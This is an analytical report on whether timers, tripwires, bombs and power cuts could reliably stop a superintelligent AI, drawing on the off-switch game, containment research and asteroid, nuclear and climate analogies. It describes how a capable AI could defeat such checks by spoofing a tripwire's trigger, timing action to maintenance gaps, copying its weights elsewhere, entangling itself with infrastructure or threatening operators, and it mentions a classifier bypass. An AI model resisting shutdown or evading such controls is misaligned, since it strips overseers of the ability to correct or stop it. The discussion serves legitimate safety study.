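# Whether simple, unintelligent mechanisms can reliably destroy a superintelligent machine

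## What the question asks

Plans for surviving a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) often fall back on a mechanism that does not think, such as a timer that cuts the power, a fuse, a bomb or an electromagnetic pulse. These mechanisms are appealing because the AI cannot persuade or bribe them. But a superintelligent AI would be far more capable than the people who installed the mechanism, and might make it ineffective well before anyone needed it.

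A mechanical timer could control the power supply of a computing cluster, the linked computers that run a large AI model. Its spring runs for seven days, and an engineer rewinds it every Monday. If nobody comes, the spring runs down, a contact opens and the cluster loses power. The timer has no software or network connection.

Suppose that the cluster runs a superintelligent machine. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped to popularise the word "superintelligence", defines it as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". These domains include electrical engineering, computer security and office politics, so we can't assume that the machine is brilliant at mathematics but bad at dealing with timers.

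The timer is a simple device, meaning a mechanism with a fixed response to a fixed condition and no model of its opponent. It is also a dead man's switch, which acts unless someone regularly signals it not to. Train drivers use one when they hold down a handle or pedal that applies the brakes if released. If the timer's spring is replaced with a meter on the cluster's outgoing data cable, set to open the same contact when traffic passes a certain level, the result is a tripwire. A tripwire is a device that monitors an AI system for a set condition and shuts down or destroys the system when the condition holds. Its trigger, here the meter and its threshold, determines when it acts. Its destructive action is what it then does, such as cutting power, erasing data or wrecking hardware. The trigger and the action can fail separately, so even a bomb that always works gives no protection if the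 machine can make the meter give a false reading.

Writers on AI policy also use "tripwire" to mean a level of capability at which a developer has promised in advance to take some precaution (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Such a promise need not involve any device.

### What counts as unintelligent

"Unintelligent" here means that the device follows one unchanging rule and contains no representation of what its opponent is, knows or might do next. The superintelligent machine has neither limit. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, points out that a train resists its brakes only with its momentum, whereas a capable AI agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and work to defeat it.

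A thermostat is clearly unintelligent. Its output follows the temperature by a fixed rule, and nothing in it represents a person who might hold a match to the sensor. Unintelligent mechanisms can still differ in how hard they are to tamper with. A short script that ends a program when memory use passes a limit is also unintelligent, but it is much more vulnerable than the thermostat because it runs on a computer, where the superintelligent machine may be able to rewrite it.

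A narrow AI classifier, a model that sorts inputs into permitted and forbidden, is a harder case, but it is better left outside the definition. Once trained, it gives the same answer to the same input. However, people train it on examples of what an opponent does, so it holds a crude statistical picture of that opponent, and nobody can write down the condition it applies. It also tends to need repair. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the AI company Anthropic had classifiers in front of its model Claude Fable 5 to divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Someone demonstrated a way round the safeguards, and Anthropic trained a classifier to block it. Much of the protection came from people noticing and responding, and a simple device is supposed to work without that.

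A single virus particle counts as simple under this definition because it has fixed chemistry and no foresight. But selection changes how a lineage of viruses responds to defences, so later generations can get past one that stopped their ancestors. The lineage does this without a model of anything, so it is unintelligent in the everyday sense, but it is not a simple device. What viruses can kill is therefore weak evidence about what a timer could destroy.

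The definition excludes a soldier with orders to cut the cable at noon whatever happens, because a soldier can spot a trick that the order doesn't cover, and can also lose heart, take a bribe or believe a forged countermand. Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found the theory of computing, thought that a person following rules could amount to a machine. *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest*, a 2017 paper on the limits of that idea, quotes his phrase "disciplined but unintelligent", which describes the order better than the soldier.

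A timer is a simple device, but a timer together with the engineer who winds it each Monday is not, because any judgement in the arrangement is the engineer's. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason why this distinction matters. In its model, a robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. If the human chooses well, waiting is worthwhile because the decision tells the robot whether the action was a good one. Suppose instead that a chance process allows the action with probability *p*, whatever its merits. If the robot expects the action to be worth *U*, waiting is worth *pU*, which is never more than max(*U*, 0), the value of the better of acting and switching off. *The Off-Switch Game* compares such a process to lightning. The robot has no positive reason to leave a switch of this kind in working order,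 and a timer on its own is much closer to lightning than to a thoughtful human.

### Destroying, pausing and containing

When the spring runs down and the cluster loses power, the machine stops running but still exists. A present-day AI model consists mainly of its weights, the stored numbers set by training. To run the model, a computer loads the weights from disk into the working memory of its chips. A power cut erases the working memory, including any unsaved work, but leaves the disk unchanged. Developers also keep backups. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophe, explains that anyone who has the weights, the supporting software and suitable hardware can restart the model, or start many copies of it, without repeating the training. A superintelligence might have a quite different design, but any mind that runs as software has some stored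 form.

So the timer only pauses the machine. To destroy it, a device would have to wipe or wreck every copy of the weights, so that no human or machine could run it again. Even then, the developer might train a similar model from the same data and code, but that would be a new machine.

The June 2026 episode was a short pause in this sense. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a sister model, Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone on June 12. Perez reports that Fable 5 was back in service worldwide by July 1. Much of what politicians call a kill switch would impose a similar pause. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain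 emergencies. Frazier complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that such proposals leave unclear what the switch would shut off.

Cutting the power may not even pause the machine. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. If the machine has already copied itself elsewhere, a possibility that *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises in its legal case for regulating AI, the timer stops only one of an unknown number of copies.

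A pause still has value because it buys time and leaves the next move to people. But Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, worries that developers would switch a stopped system back on and make the next shutdown harder to trigger, so they could get the work they wanted out of it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, would deliberately allow revival by letting a superintelligence leave backups in special storage before people killed it everywhere else. That also counts as a pause by the standard used here.

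Containing a machine means letting it run while limiting what it can reach. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines the task as preventing an AI from tampering with its environment without authorization while keeping the developers' observations of it trustworthy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for a machine with broad abilities at or above the human level. A sealed room can contain a machine without destroying it, but the two aims are connected, because a bomb in the basement destroys a machine only if the machine is still confined to the building.

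### Where the idea comes from

In a 1951 radio address that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote, Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but added that even so humans, as a species, should feel greatly humbled.

Most discussion of tripwires goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom separates methods that shape a machine's goals from methods that limit what it can do, which he calls capability control. Tripwires are a form of capability control, as are confining the machine, giving it incentives to cooperate, and stunting it with slow hardware or little data. He describes tripwires as mechanisms that "automatically detect and react to various kinds of containment failure". A tripwire might respond to the machine's behaviour, an ability it acquires or a change in its internal workings. Destruction was part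 of the idea early on. John Danaher, summarising the chapter for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, writes that crossing a tripwire would lead to the project being "shut down and destroyed".

Bostrom did not think that tripwires would be enough. By Danaher's account, he thought they were useful during development and alongside other methods, but expected that an advanced AI might subvert them in unanticipated ways and that developers might lose patience with devices that kept halting their work. Katja Grace, in her reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13*, added that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, which lets less careful developers get ahead. She also quoted a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who was unconvinced that switching the machine off should be so hard and suggested shutting down the power station if necessary. Their disagreement covers most of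 the question this report addresses, though neither side had yet said what sort of machine it had in mind.

Later work on containment described tripwires more precisely and gave them more modest aims. Babcock and colleagues define a tripwire as any check, made while the program runs, that the AI seems to be operating correctly. The response may do no more than halt the AI and notify the developers. They require that the AI be unable to remove its tripwires or inspect them in detail. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) discusses Bostrom's list of weaknesses and notes that the extreme remedy of complete isolation, say in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, may mean giving up the benefits of having the machine. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that existing proposals need someone to specify in advance the forbidden condition that acts as the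 trigger, and doubts that any such condition could hold up against a sufficiently intelligent agent.

Conitzer argues that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. So if a device waits until the machine is dangerously capable before shutting it down, the machine will by then be able to prevent the shutdown. He proposes a shutdown-seeking AI, whose main goal is to be shut down.

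### What "reliably" requires

Clegg's power station would work on some occasions, but to call a mechanism reliable, we need at least a figure for how often it works. If a device succeeds 99 times in 100 and the world relies on devices like it on 50 independent occasions, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. That is too low if a single failure could end everything.

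The number also has to hold for years. Suppose a timer has a 1% chance each year of jamming without anyone noticing. After twenty years, the chance that it has jammed is about 18%. Regular tests would bring that down, and an engineer can easily test a timer by letting it run out, but detonating a bomb under the building to test it would use it up.

A device can miss an alarm, by failing to act when the machine is dangerous, or raise a false alarm, by acting when it is not. Perez illustrates both errors with the red button beside an escalator. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man later died. But a person who presses the button for no reason can injure everyone on board. It is easy to build a device that never misses an alarm, since it can simply destroy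 the machine as soon as anyone switches the machine on. A useful device must also keep false alarms rare enough that its owners do not disconnect it.

Most of the difficulty, though, comes from the opponent's freedom to choose when to act. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes reliable programs, which have to survive random errors and mistakes, from secure ones, which have to survive an intelligent adversary who wants them to fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". Dead man's switches on trains mostly face random faults, and even then they sometimes fail. In 2003, south of Sydney, a driver died of a heart attack and his slumped body kept the pedal down.

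The timer is less reliable against an adversary than against random danger. Suppose maintenance disables it for nine hours a year. If danger arrives at random, the timer's success rate is 99.9%. If the machine can learn the maintenance schedule and wait for those hours, the success rate is zero. The weekly winding creates another weakness. A machine that starts to misbehave on Monday afternoon has nearly seven days before the power goes off, even if the engineer immediately decides never to wind the timer again.

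### Two claims

People who ask whether something unintelligent could destroy a superintelligence may be asking about either of two claims. The possibility claim is that some unintelligent thing could destroy some superintelligence. The reliability claim is that people could build a simple device that would destroy a superintelligence almost every time they needed it to.

The possibility claim can be true while the reliability claim is false. Suppose a superintelligence's only copy sits in one building, and lightning starts a fire that destroys the building and the weights. The possibility claim is true, because something unintelligent destroyed the machine. Now suppose that during the month before the fire, the machine had found and quietly disabled every timer, fuse and bomb its makers had installed, and would have done the same to any others they could have built. The reliability claim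 is then false despite the fire, because nobody built the lightning or could have used it when the machine turned dangerous.

Both claims appear within a few lines of each other in Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's paper. They write that a superintelligence will have no supernatural abilities and will be subject to the same laws of nature as people are. This is hard to dispute, and it supports the possibility claim. They then hypothesize that simple, well-placed circuit-breakers could offset the machine's advantage in handling complex systems, provided that the breakers are outside its direct or indirect access. This hypothesis is much closer to the reliability claim, and it does not follow from the laws of nature. It depends on that condition, and so on whether people can keep anything out of the indirect reach of a machine that can talk to the engineer who holds the key.

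One good example is enough to show that a simple mechanism can destroy a superintelligent machine. Showing that it can do so reliably requires explaining who builds the device, what sets it off, how many copies of the machine exist by then, and why the machine has not already disabled it.

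## Asteroids, nuclear weapons and climate change as unintelligent threats

People who defend the possibility claim often start from dangers to humanity. Their argument has four steps:

1. Humans are far more intelligent than any asteroid.
2. An asteroid could still destroy humanity.
3. So being far more intelligent than a thing does not make anyone invulnerable to it.
4. So something unintelligent may be able to destroy a superintelligence too.

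Other versions put nuclear weapons or climate change in place of the asteroid.

Nobody disputes step 1, and step 2 is true at least of a large enough asteroid. Step 3 follows from them, because one counterexample is enough to refute the general rule that a mind is safe from anything much less intelligent than itself.

Step 4 is weaker than it seems. Rejecting the rule removes one reason to think a superintelligence is invulnerable, but it doesn't show that one is vulnerable, because an unintelligent threat that can destroy some intelligent beings may not be able to destroy a superintelligence.

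To protect itself from an asteroid, a creature must be able to find it, work out its path and push it aside. That depends on the creature's own abilities, its equipment and the difficulty of the job, not on how much more intelligent it is than the asteroid. A lizard is also more intelligent than an asteroid, but it cannot deflect one. A defender of the analogy between people and machines might argue that people are already far more intelligent than an asteroid and are still vulnerable, so a wider gap should not help a machine. But the human case shows only that human abilities have fallen short of some threats, and a superintelligence has greater abilities by definition. The analogy therefore applies to it only for threats that no mind could stop, or that strike before a mind has done anything about them.

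### A mind and its tools

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, divides every danger into a central system, which has some degree of intelligence, and the peripheral systems through which it changes the world. Stalin's brain was a central system, and the Soviet security apparatus was the peripheral system that let it kill a million people in 1937 and 1938. In Switzerland, without that apparatus, the same brain could not have done so. Sotos classes an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs as a peripheral system with a "zero-intelligence central system", along with the smallpox virus and the Black Death.

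He wanted to decide where to spend money on safety. He concluded that people should worry less about how clever a hostile mind might be and more about the weapons, laboratories and networks within its reach. His conclusion concerns threats to people, but it gives some support to the possibility claim because it implies that great destruction does not require great intelligence.

Sotos also charts when various threats to civilization first appeared and what kind of mind, if any, produced them. He lists only meteors and supervolcanoes under "none". Nuclear weapons and climate change appear later, in the column for humans working with specialised computers. So by his classification, two of the three favourite examples are not cases of something unintelligent acting alone.

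Sotos writes that snakes, despite their tiny brains, bite 5 million people every year and kill 100,000 of them. He is replying to Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might be as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond beetles, and so might foresee every defence. He adds that a new superintelligence might be vulnerable for a time, while it waited for physical things its plans required.

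The snakebite figures are about right. About one bite in 50 is fatal, and snakes kill roughly one person in 80,000 each year, but they have never come close to wiping out humanity. Most of the deaths occur in rural South Asia and Africa, among people who live far from a clinic with antivenom. Australia has some of the most venomous snakes in the world but only two or three deaths in a typical year. Snakes therefore kill mostly where people lack the products of human intelligence, such as antivenom. A superintelligence could also be vulnerable if it understood a danger perfectly but had no equipment to deal with it.

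A snake is also not a simple device. It has a brain, and its venom evolved over millions of years to work against the bodies of other animals. The smallpox virus is unintelligent, but it is an awkward example because people learned how to stop it. It helped to bring down the Aztecs, but vaccination later eradicated the disease, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it gone in 1980.

A forum post, *consider the humble rock*, makes a related argument based on how often simple things cause harm. People who prepare for street fights plan for knives, although an attacker is more likely to pick up a brick or a bottle, and people who think about poison imagine cyanide, although common painkillers do more harm. In the post's phrase, what kills is "the minimum viable thing". This seems sensible as a point about where to look for danger, but it doesn't help much in predicting who would win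 a given encounter, because common things injure more people partly by being common. The rock in a street fight is also thrown by a person, who chooses when to throw it.

### Asteroids

Asteroids are the clearest of the three examples of an unintelligent threat, since nobody designs or aims them. Sixty-six million years ago, an asteroid 10 to 15 km across struck what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula and left the Chicxulub crater, which is about 200 km wide. Around three quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds.

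Estimates of the energy of the Chicxulub impact run from about 1 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²³ joules. *The Zhamanshin Impact Event* (2026), a study of a much smaller impact, considers an explosion of 240,000 megatons, 16,000 times as energetic as the one that flattened the forest at Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908. That is 0.33% of the energy of Chicxulub, which therefore comes to about 73 million megatons. The B83, a large American thermonuclear bomb, yields up to 1.2 megatons (Nielsen, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2023). It would take about 60 million B83s to match the asteroid, and the world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads of all kinds.

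Most deaths occurred far from the crater. The impact threw up dust, soot and sulfur compounds, which spread around the Earth within about five hours in simulations. The cloud blocked sunlight, so the surface cooled and plants stopped growing. In a modelling study summarised by Scimex, a science news service, fine dust stayed in the air for up to 15 years, cooled the surface by as much as 15 °C and blocked photosynthesis for more than 600 days.

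Researchers are still studying how severe the darkness was. In *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025) measured sulfur in rock layers from the time of the impact. They estimated that the impact released 67 ± 39 billion tonnes of sulfur, about a fifth of the amount in earlier simulations, which suggests a milder winter. The location of the impact also mattered. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* attributes much of the cooling to soot from oil-bearing rock at the site, and calculates that only about 13% of the Earth's surface held enough of this material to cause a mass extinction.

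A second Chicxulub impact would not necessarily kill everyone. Small mammals and birds survived the first, and people would have stored food, greenhouses and power stations, although the world keeps less than a year's supply of grain. A much larger body, say 100 km across, would kill everyone, but the largest known near-Earth asteroid is under 40 km wide. Step 2 of the argument is therefore true as a matter of physics but less certain for any asteroid likely to hit Earth.

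The asteroid example has also become less secure because people now search for asteroids. Since systematic searches began in the 1990s, astronomers have found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, none of which is due to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. But by 2025 they had found fewer than half of those over 140 metres across, which could devastate a region. In 2013 an object about 20 metres wide approached unseen from the direction of the Sun and exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, where broken glass and other effects of the blast injured about 1,500 people.

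#### The deflection test

On 26 September 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth (Greenwood, 2026, *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*). NASA chose a pair because telescopes could time the smaller asteroid's orbit before and after the crash.

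The DART spacecraft's impact on Dimorphos had to change the moon's orbital period around Didymos by at least 73 seconds to count as a success, according to *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025). It shortened the period from about 11.92 hours to 11.37. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) refines the change to 33.240 minutes, with an uncertainty of about 1.5 seconds.

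The result was so large because the crash threw rubble off the surface, and the recoil pushed the asteroid the other way. Planetary scientists measure this effect with a factor, β, the total momentum given to the asteroid divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. If the spacecraft had stuck to the surface without throwing off any rubble, β would have been 1. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, reconstructed the debris cloud from images and estimated β at 2.13 ± 0.19, so the rubble contributed slightly more push than the spacecraft did. In their representative simulation, 71% of the recoil came from only 4% of the mass thrown off.

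Before the test, predictions for β ranged from 1 to 5, because the value depended on how the asteroid's rubble surface would break up and nobody had seen that surface in detail. The European Space Agency (ESA) probe Hera reached the pair in November 2026 and found more surprises, according to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026). Scientists had debated whether Dimorphos would have a crater, a new shape or no visible change, and Greenwood quotes the mission's lead scientist as saying that all three were true. One face is now a crater as wide as the asteroid, the other regions look as they did in 2022, and the whole body is tumbling. A more intelligent species might have made better guesses, but it would still have needed to hit the asteroid or inspect it. A superintelligence could likewise be caught out by a physical fact that it had never had a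 chance to observe.

A small push is useful only if it comes early. When a push speeds up or slows down an asteroid along its path, the resulting shift in position after several orbits is roughly

shift ≈ 3 × (change in speed) × (time).

Suppose a push changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second. After ten years the asteroid is about 9,500 km from where it would have been. That is more than the Earth's radius of 6,400 km, so the push may turn a hit into a miss. After one year the shift is about 950 km, and the asteroid probably still hits.

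The same formula shows that people are far from being able to deflect an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. An asteroid 10 km wide and of the same density would have about 290,000 times the mass, so the same push would change its speed 290,000 times less. Shifting it by the radius of the Earth would take around seven million years. A real attempt would use many larger impactors or nuclear explosions, but people are safe from such an object today mainly because astronomers have looked and found none on its way.

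The test weakens the analogy somewhat. No species on Earth could defend itself against asteroids until humans acquired telescopes, orbital mechanics and rockets, and the threat is now becoming manageable. Humans were about as intelligent 50,000 years ago as they are now, but they could have done nothing to stop an asteroid. The protection came from knowledge and equipment that people built up over centuries, and from having decades of warning. A superintelligence might gather knowledge much faster, but it would start with whatever equipment its makers had given it.

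Asteroids are also unusually easy to predict. They follow the law of gravity and don't react to being observed, so an astronomer can calculate where one will be in 2080. A simple device has the same weakness, since anyone who learns its rule can predict what it will do.

### Nuclear weapons

A fission bomb depends on a simple chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium or plutonium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which split other nuclei. If the number of splits doubles at each step, 80 steps give 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, enough to consume roughly half a kilogram of uranium. The whole sequence takes less than a millionth of a second and requires no thought. A bomb that falls freely and explodes at a set height meets the definition of a simple device from the moment it leaves the aircraft.

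Developing the atomic bomb took a great deal of thought. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing two inert lumps of material together very fast. Nielsen observes that the idea of this destroying a city seems absurd to anyone who doesn't know about relativity, particle physics and branching processes. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces, who had taught physics and chemistry, thought the bomb would never go off. The project to build it cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars.

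Nielsen concludes that matter can be arranged in so many ways that chance explores almost none of them, even over billions of years, so dangerous weapons usually come from people who understand enough to search in the right place. The natural history of uranium is consistent with this. About two billion years ago, at Oklo in what is now Gabon, groundwater seeping through rich uranium ore started a chain reaction that ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years, giving off gentle heat without ever exploding.

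This lesson gives mixed evidence on whether simple mechanisms can reliably destroy a superintelligence. It does suggest that very simple mechanisms with enormous effects may remain undiscovered. Nielsen illustrates this possibility well with an imagined planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there. Yet a little oxygen and a strong enough spark would set the sand alight, and the fire would sustain itself by breaking down the carbon dioxide and spread across the planet. However intelligent the inhabitants were, an accidental spark might kill them all if they had never studied that chemistry.

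But when someone has to search for the mechanism, the better searcher has the advantage. On the magnesium planet, the best chemists are the people most likely to discover the danger and the best able to guard against it. A superintelligence would be better than humans at both finding such dangers and guarding against them.

People also choose a nuclear weapon's target and when to use it. In August 1945, the crew carrying the second atomic bomb made three passes over Kokura, could not see the aiming point through smoke and haze, and flew on to Nagasaki. A mindless process would not have responded to poor visibility by switching to another city. The people in both cities were as intelligent as the people who built the bomb, so the attack does not show what happens when the target is much more intelligent than the attacker.

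#### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The blast, heat and radiation of a large nuclear war would kill many millions of people in the first days. Estimates vary mostly because researchers assume different targets. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between NATO and Russia and estimated 34 million deaths in the first few hours. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues assumed that far more of the weapons would be aimed at cities, and estimated 360 million direct deaths in a war between the United States and Russia.

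Xia's team estimated that famine after a nuclear war could kill more people than the attacks themselves. If soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it dims the Sun for years and crops fail. The team estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve within two years of a US–Russian war. For a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons, they estimated 27 million direct deaths and about 255 million from hunger.

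Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory dispute how much soot the fires would lift into the stratosphere. They simulated the smaller war in 2018 and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the global cooling was slight. The famine researchers replied that the Los Alamos team had chosen a target area with too little to burn, and that a denser city would have produced a firestorm with a much stronger updraft. Both sides are modelling an event that very few cities have experienced, and their results depend heavily on how much fuel they assume. The famine figures also depend on the assumption that countries stop trading food. Researchers who study emergency food supplies think that seaweed farming, simple greenhouses and sugar made from wood could feed many of the people who die in the models.

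Even if famine after a nuclear war killed 5 billion people, nearly 3 billion would survive, and countries such as Australia and New Zealand would fare better than most. It would be the worst event in history, but it would not cause human extinction. A machine does not need food, so famine would not harm it directly. However, it might lose its power supply, and a nuclear weapon detonated high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics.

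Nuclear weapons show that people can pack overwhelming destructive power into a fairly small object with a simple mechanism. No computer survives at the centre of a nuclear explosion, however intelligent the program running on it. Nielsen was struck by how cheap this has become, and calculates that the B83 costs about $8,000 per kilotonne, while the same energy would cost about $50,000 as electricity. The difficulty is deciding when to use the weapon and controlling who can use it. Sotos notes that the United States has spent decades on safeguards against unauthorised launches.

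### Climate change

Climate change is the slowest of the three threats and has no single moment of impact. Burning coal, oil and gas has raised the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to about 425. The gas traps heat, and 2024 was about 1.55 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century. The WHO expects some 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress. This estimate covers only the effects the WHO could model, and leaves out wars, migration and most effects of storms and floods.

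People are causing climate change themselves by altering the air and water they depend on, mostly as a by-product of keeping warm and travelling. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much the planet might warm with extra carbon dioxide. Governments have negotiated over the subject since about 1990, but yearly emissions from fossil fuels are now roughly 60% higher than they were then. Climate change looks like a threat that intelligent beings fully understand and cannot escape, which would make it the best of the three analogies.

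A common explanation is that humanity doesn't act as one agent. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage around the world. The cut is worth making for humanity as a whole, but a country that would suffer 2% of the damage gains only $4 for its $50, so it does better to let others pay. In general, if a cut costs *c* and prevents damage *b*, a self-interested party that bears a share *s* of the damage will make the cut only when *sb* is greater than *c*. A single agent that bore all the damage would have *s* = 1, so it would make every cut that prevents more damage than it costs.

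Bostrom calls the present state of the world, with its many independent actors and weak global institutions, the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen quotes Bostrom's description of this condition as having "no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems". If that is why climate change continues, the example provides little evidence about a superintelligence that makes all its own decisions. It could still apply to a machine that had split into many copies with different aims.

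The explanation is incomplete, however. People solved a similar problem in 1987, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes turned out to be cheap, so *c* was low. This suggests that another way to solve the climate problem is to make clean energy so cheap that each country switches for its own benefit. Solar panels and batteries are already doing part of this. Finding cheaper technology takes intelligence, and arguably so does designing a treaty that countries want to keep. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people make about AI risk, records several speakers who argue that AI could help people with dangers that are beyond present human abilities, such as nuclear weapons and climate change.

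If those speakers are right that people are not yet clever enough to stop it, climate change is no evidence that a more intelligent machine would be vulnerable, because greater intelligence could remove the threat. If the trouble instead comes from divided control, climate change is still a poor model of what might destroy a superintelligence, because a single machine might not have that problem.

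An agent with no one else to coordinate with can still knowingly harm itself, though. Many smokers know the risk and carry on until smoking kills them. Perhaps a superintelligence would not have their weakness of will, but it could face the same choice between a benefit now and harm decades later. If it cared mainly about the near future, it might knowingly damage something it would need later. Delay also makes ignorance more dangerous. Much of the carbon dioxide that people release stays in the air for centuries, and they had built an economy on fossil fuels before most of them knew that it mattered. Any agent that depends on a slowly changing environment might make a similar mistake before it had enough data to recognize it.

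#### Whether it could cause extinction

Writers on catastrophic risk disagree about whether climate change could cause human extinction. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argued that scientists had studied the effects of extreme warming too little and that extinction was a possibility worth investigating, less from heat alone than from heat combined with famine, war and disease. Matthew Burgess and others replied in the same journal that research already relied heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a book on such risks, put the chance that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000, counting both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He gave the same estimate for nuclear war and about 1 in a million for asteroids and comets.

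A reader of *consider the humble rock* makes the intuitive argument against extinction that humans lived as hunter-gatherers for a very long time and in every climate, so anything that doesn't kill them all at once, and isn't trying to, will probably leave survivors. The post itself is more pessimistic. It says that people would survive a collapse, but that the survivors are unlikely to include the right people, with the right tools, who would keep going for generations. Neither the reader nor the post gives numbers. The reader's distinction between threats that are trying to kill people and threats that aren't is still useful, because an unintelligent process doesn't seek out survivors and so needs overwhelming force or luck to kill the last of a capable, scattered population.

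### From threats to devices

These examples all support the claim that an unintelligent mechanism can destroy a superintelligent machine, but to different degrees. Asteroids support it best, because no mind directs them and a big enough impact would destroy any machine within its reach, whatever the machine knew. However, people cannot produce an asteroid impact on demand. Nuclear weapons show that people can build the destructive part of such a device, though so far they have mostly relied on humans to trigger it. Climate change supports the narrower point that an intelligent agent can go on damaging something it depends on, and it is unclear how much of that would apply to a single machine. Snakes show that the more intelligent side can lose an individual encounter when it lacks the right equipment.

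These examples, even together, do not support the claim that simple mechanisms can reliably destroy a superintelligent machine, because none involves a weaker party building a device against a stronger one that can study it. The asteroid had no builder, and the dinosaurs could not study it. The builders of the atomic bomb were no less intelligent than its victims. Climate change has no opposing side, and the snake is a product of natural selection.

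When someone builds a mechanism to destroy a target of very different intelligence, the builder is usually the more intelligent of the two. People set traps for bears, and a good trap works because the bear does not understand what it is for. Testing whether simple mechanisms can reliably destroy a superintelligent machine would require cases in which the less intelligent side builds the trap.

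## Whether a smarter opponent can always defeat a simple device

Nick Bostrom argues that people might not be able to switch off a dangerous machine. "Why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity?" he asked in a 2015 talk, which IBTimes UK covered in *AI expert Nick Bostrom*. He said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to do so, but that people can anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent machine, he argued, would be much better at this than people are.

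Chimpanzees have never tried to build a device that kills people, so their case doesn't show how well one would work. They also had no say in how humans came about, whereas the makers of a machine choose its wiring, its power supply and the building that houses it. They can also install a timer or a bomb before they turn the machine on, when it can't interfere. Pessimists think this advantage would not be enough.

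### The pessimists' argument

Their argument has four steps:

1. The machine learns that the device exists.
2. The machine wants to survive.
3. It finds a weakness in the device, or in something the device depends on.
4. It uses the weakness before the device acts.

Sotos understands Bostrom to believe that a superintelligence would foresee and evade every defence people could devise. A forum essay, *option control*, considers the related hypothesis that only another superintelligent AI could stop a superintelligent AI from gaining the power to take over. The essay calls this "worryingly plausible" but not fully obvious. If the hypothesis is true, no timer or bomb is enough on its own.

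In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue that people cannot rely on shutdown as a last chance to intervene. They quote Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who suggested in 2016 that people would notice a machine trying to wipe them out and would turn the computers off. They reply that a superintelligence would anticipate this and prepare. It might keep copies of itself in many places, become so entangled with power grids and banks that a shutdown would cause chaos, or threaten harm if anyone tried to turn it off. They see more hope in deciding beforehand whether to build the machine, although developers would then have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop.

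These countermeasures vary in how well they work against a timer. Threats can frighten a person standing beside a switch but have no effect on a timer's spring, though they could frighten the engineer into rewinding it. Copies of the machine elsewhere would defeat both the timer and the person. Swoboda and colleagues also rely heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which includes planning and persuasion far beyond human ability. But this definition only compares the machine with people, and some tasks are too hard for anyone. A chess grandmaster, for example, is far better than a beginner but can't win if she starts with only her king.

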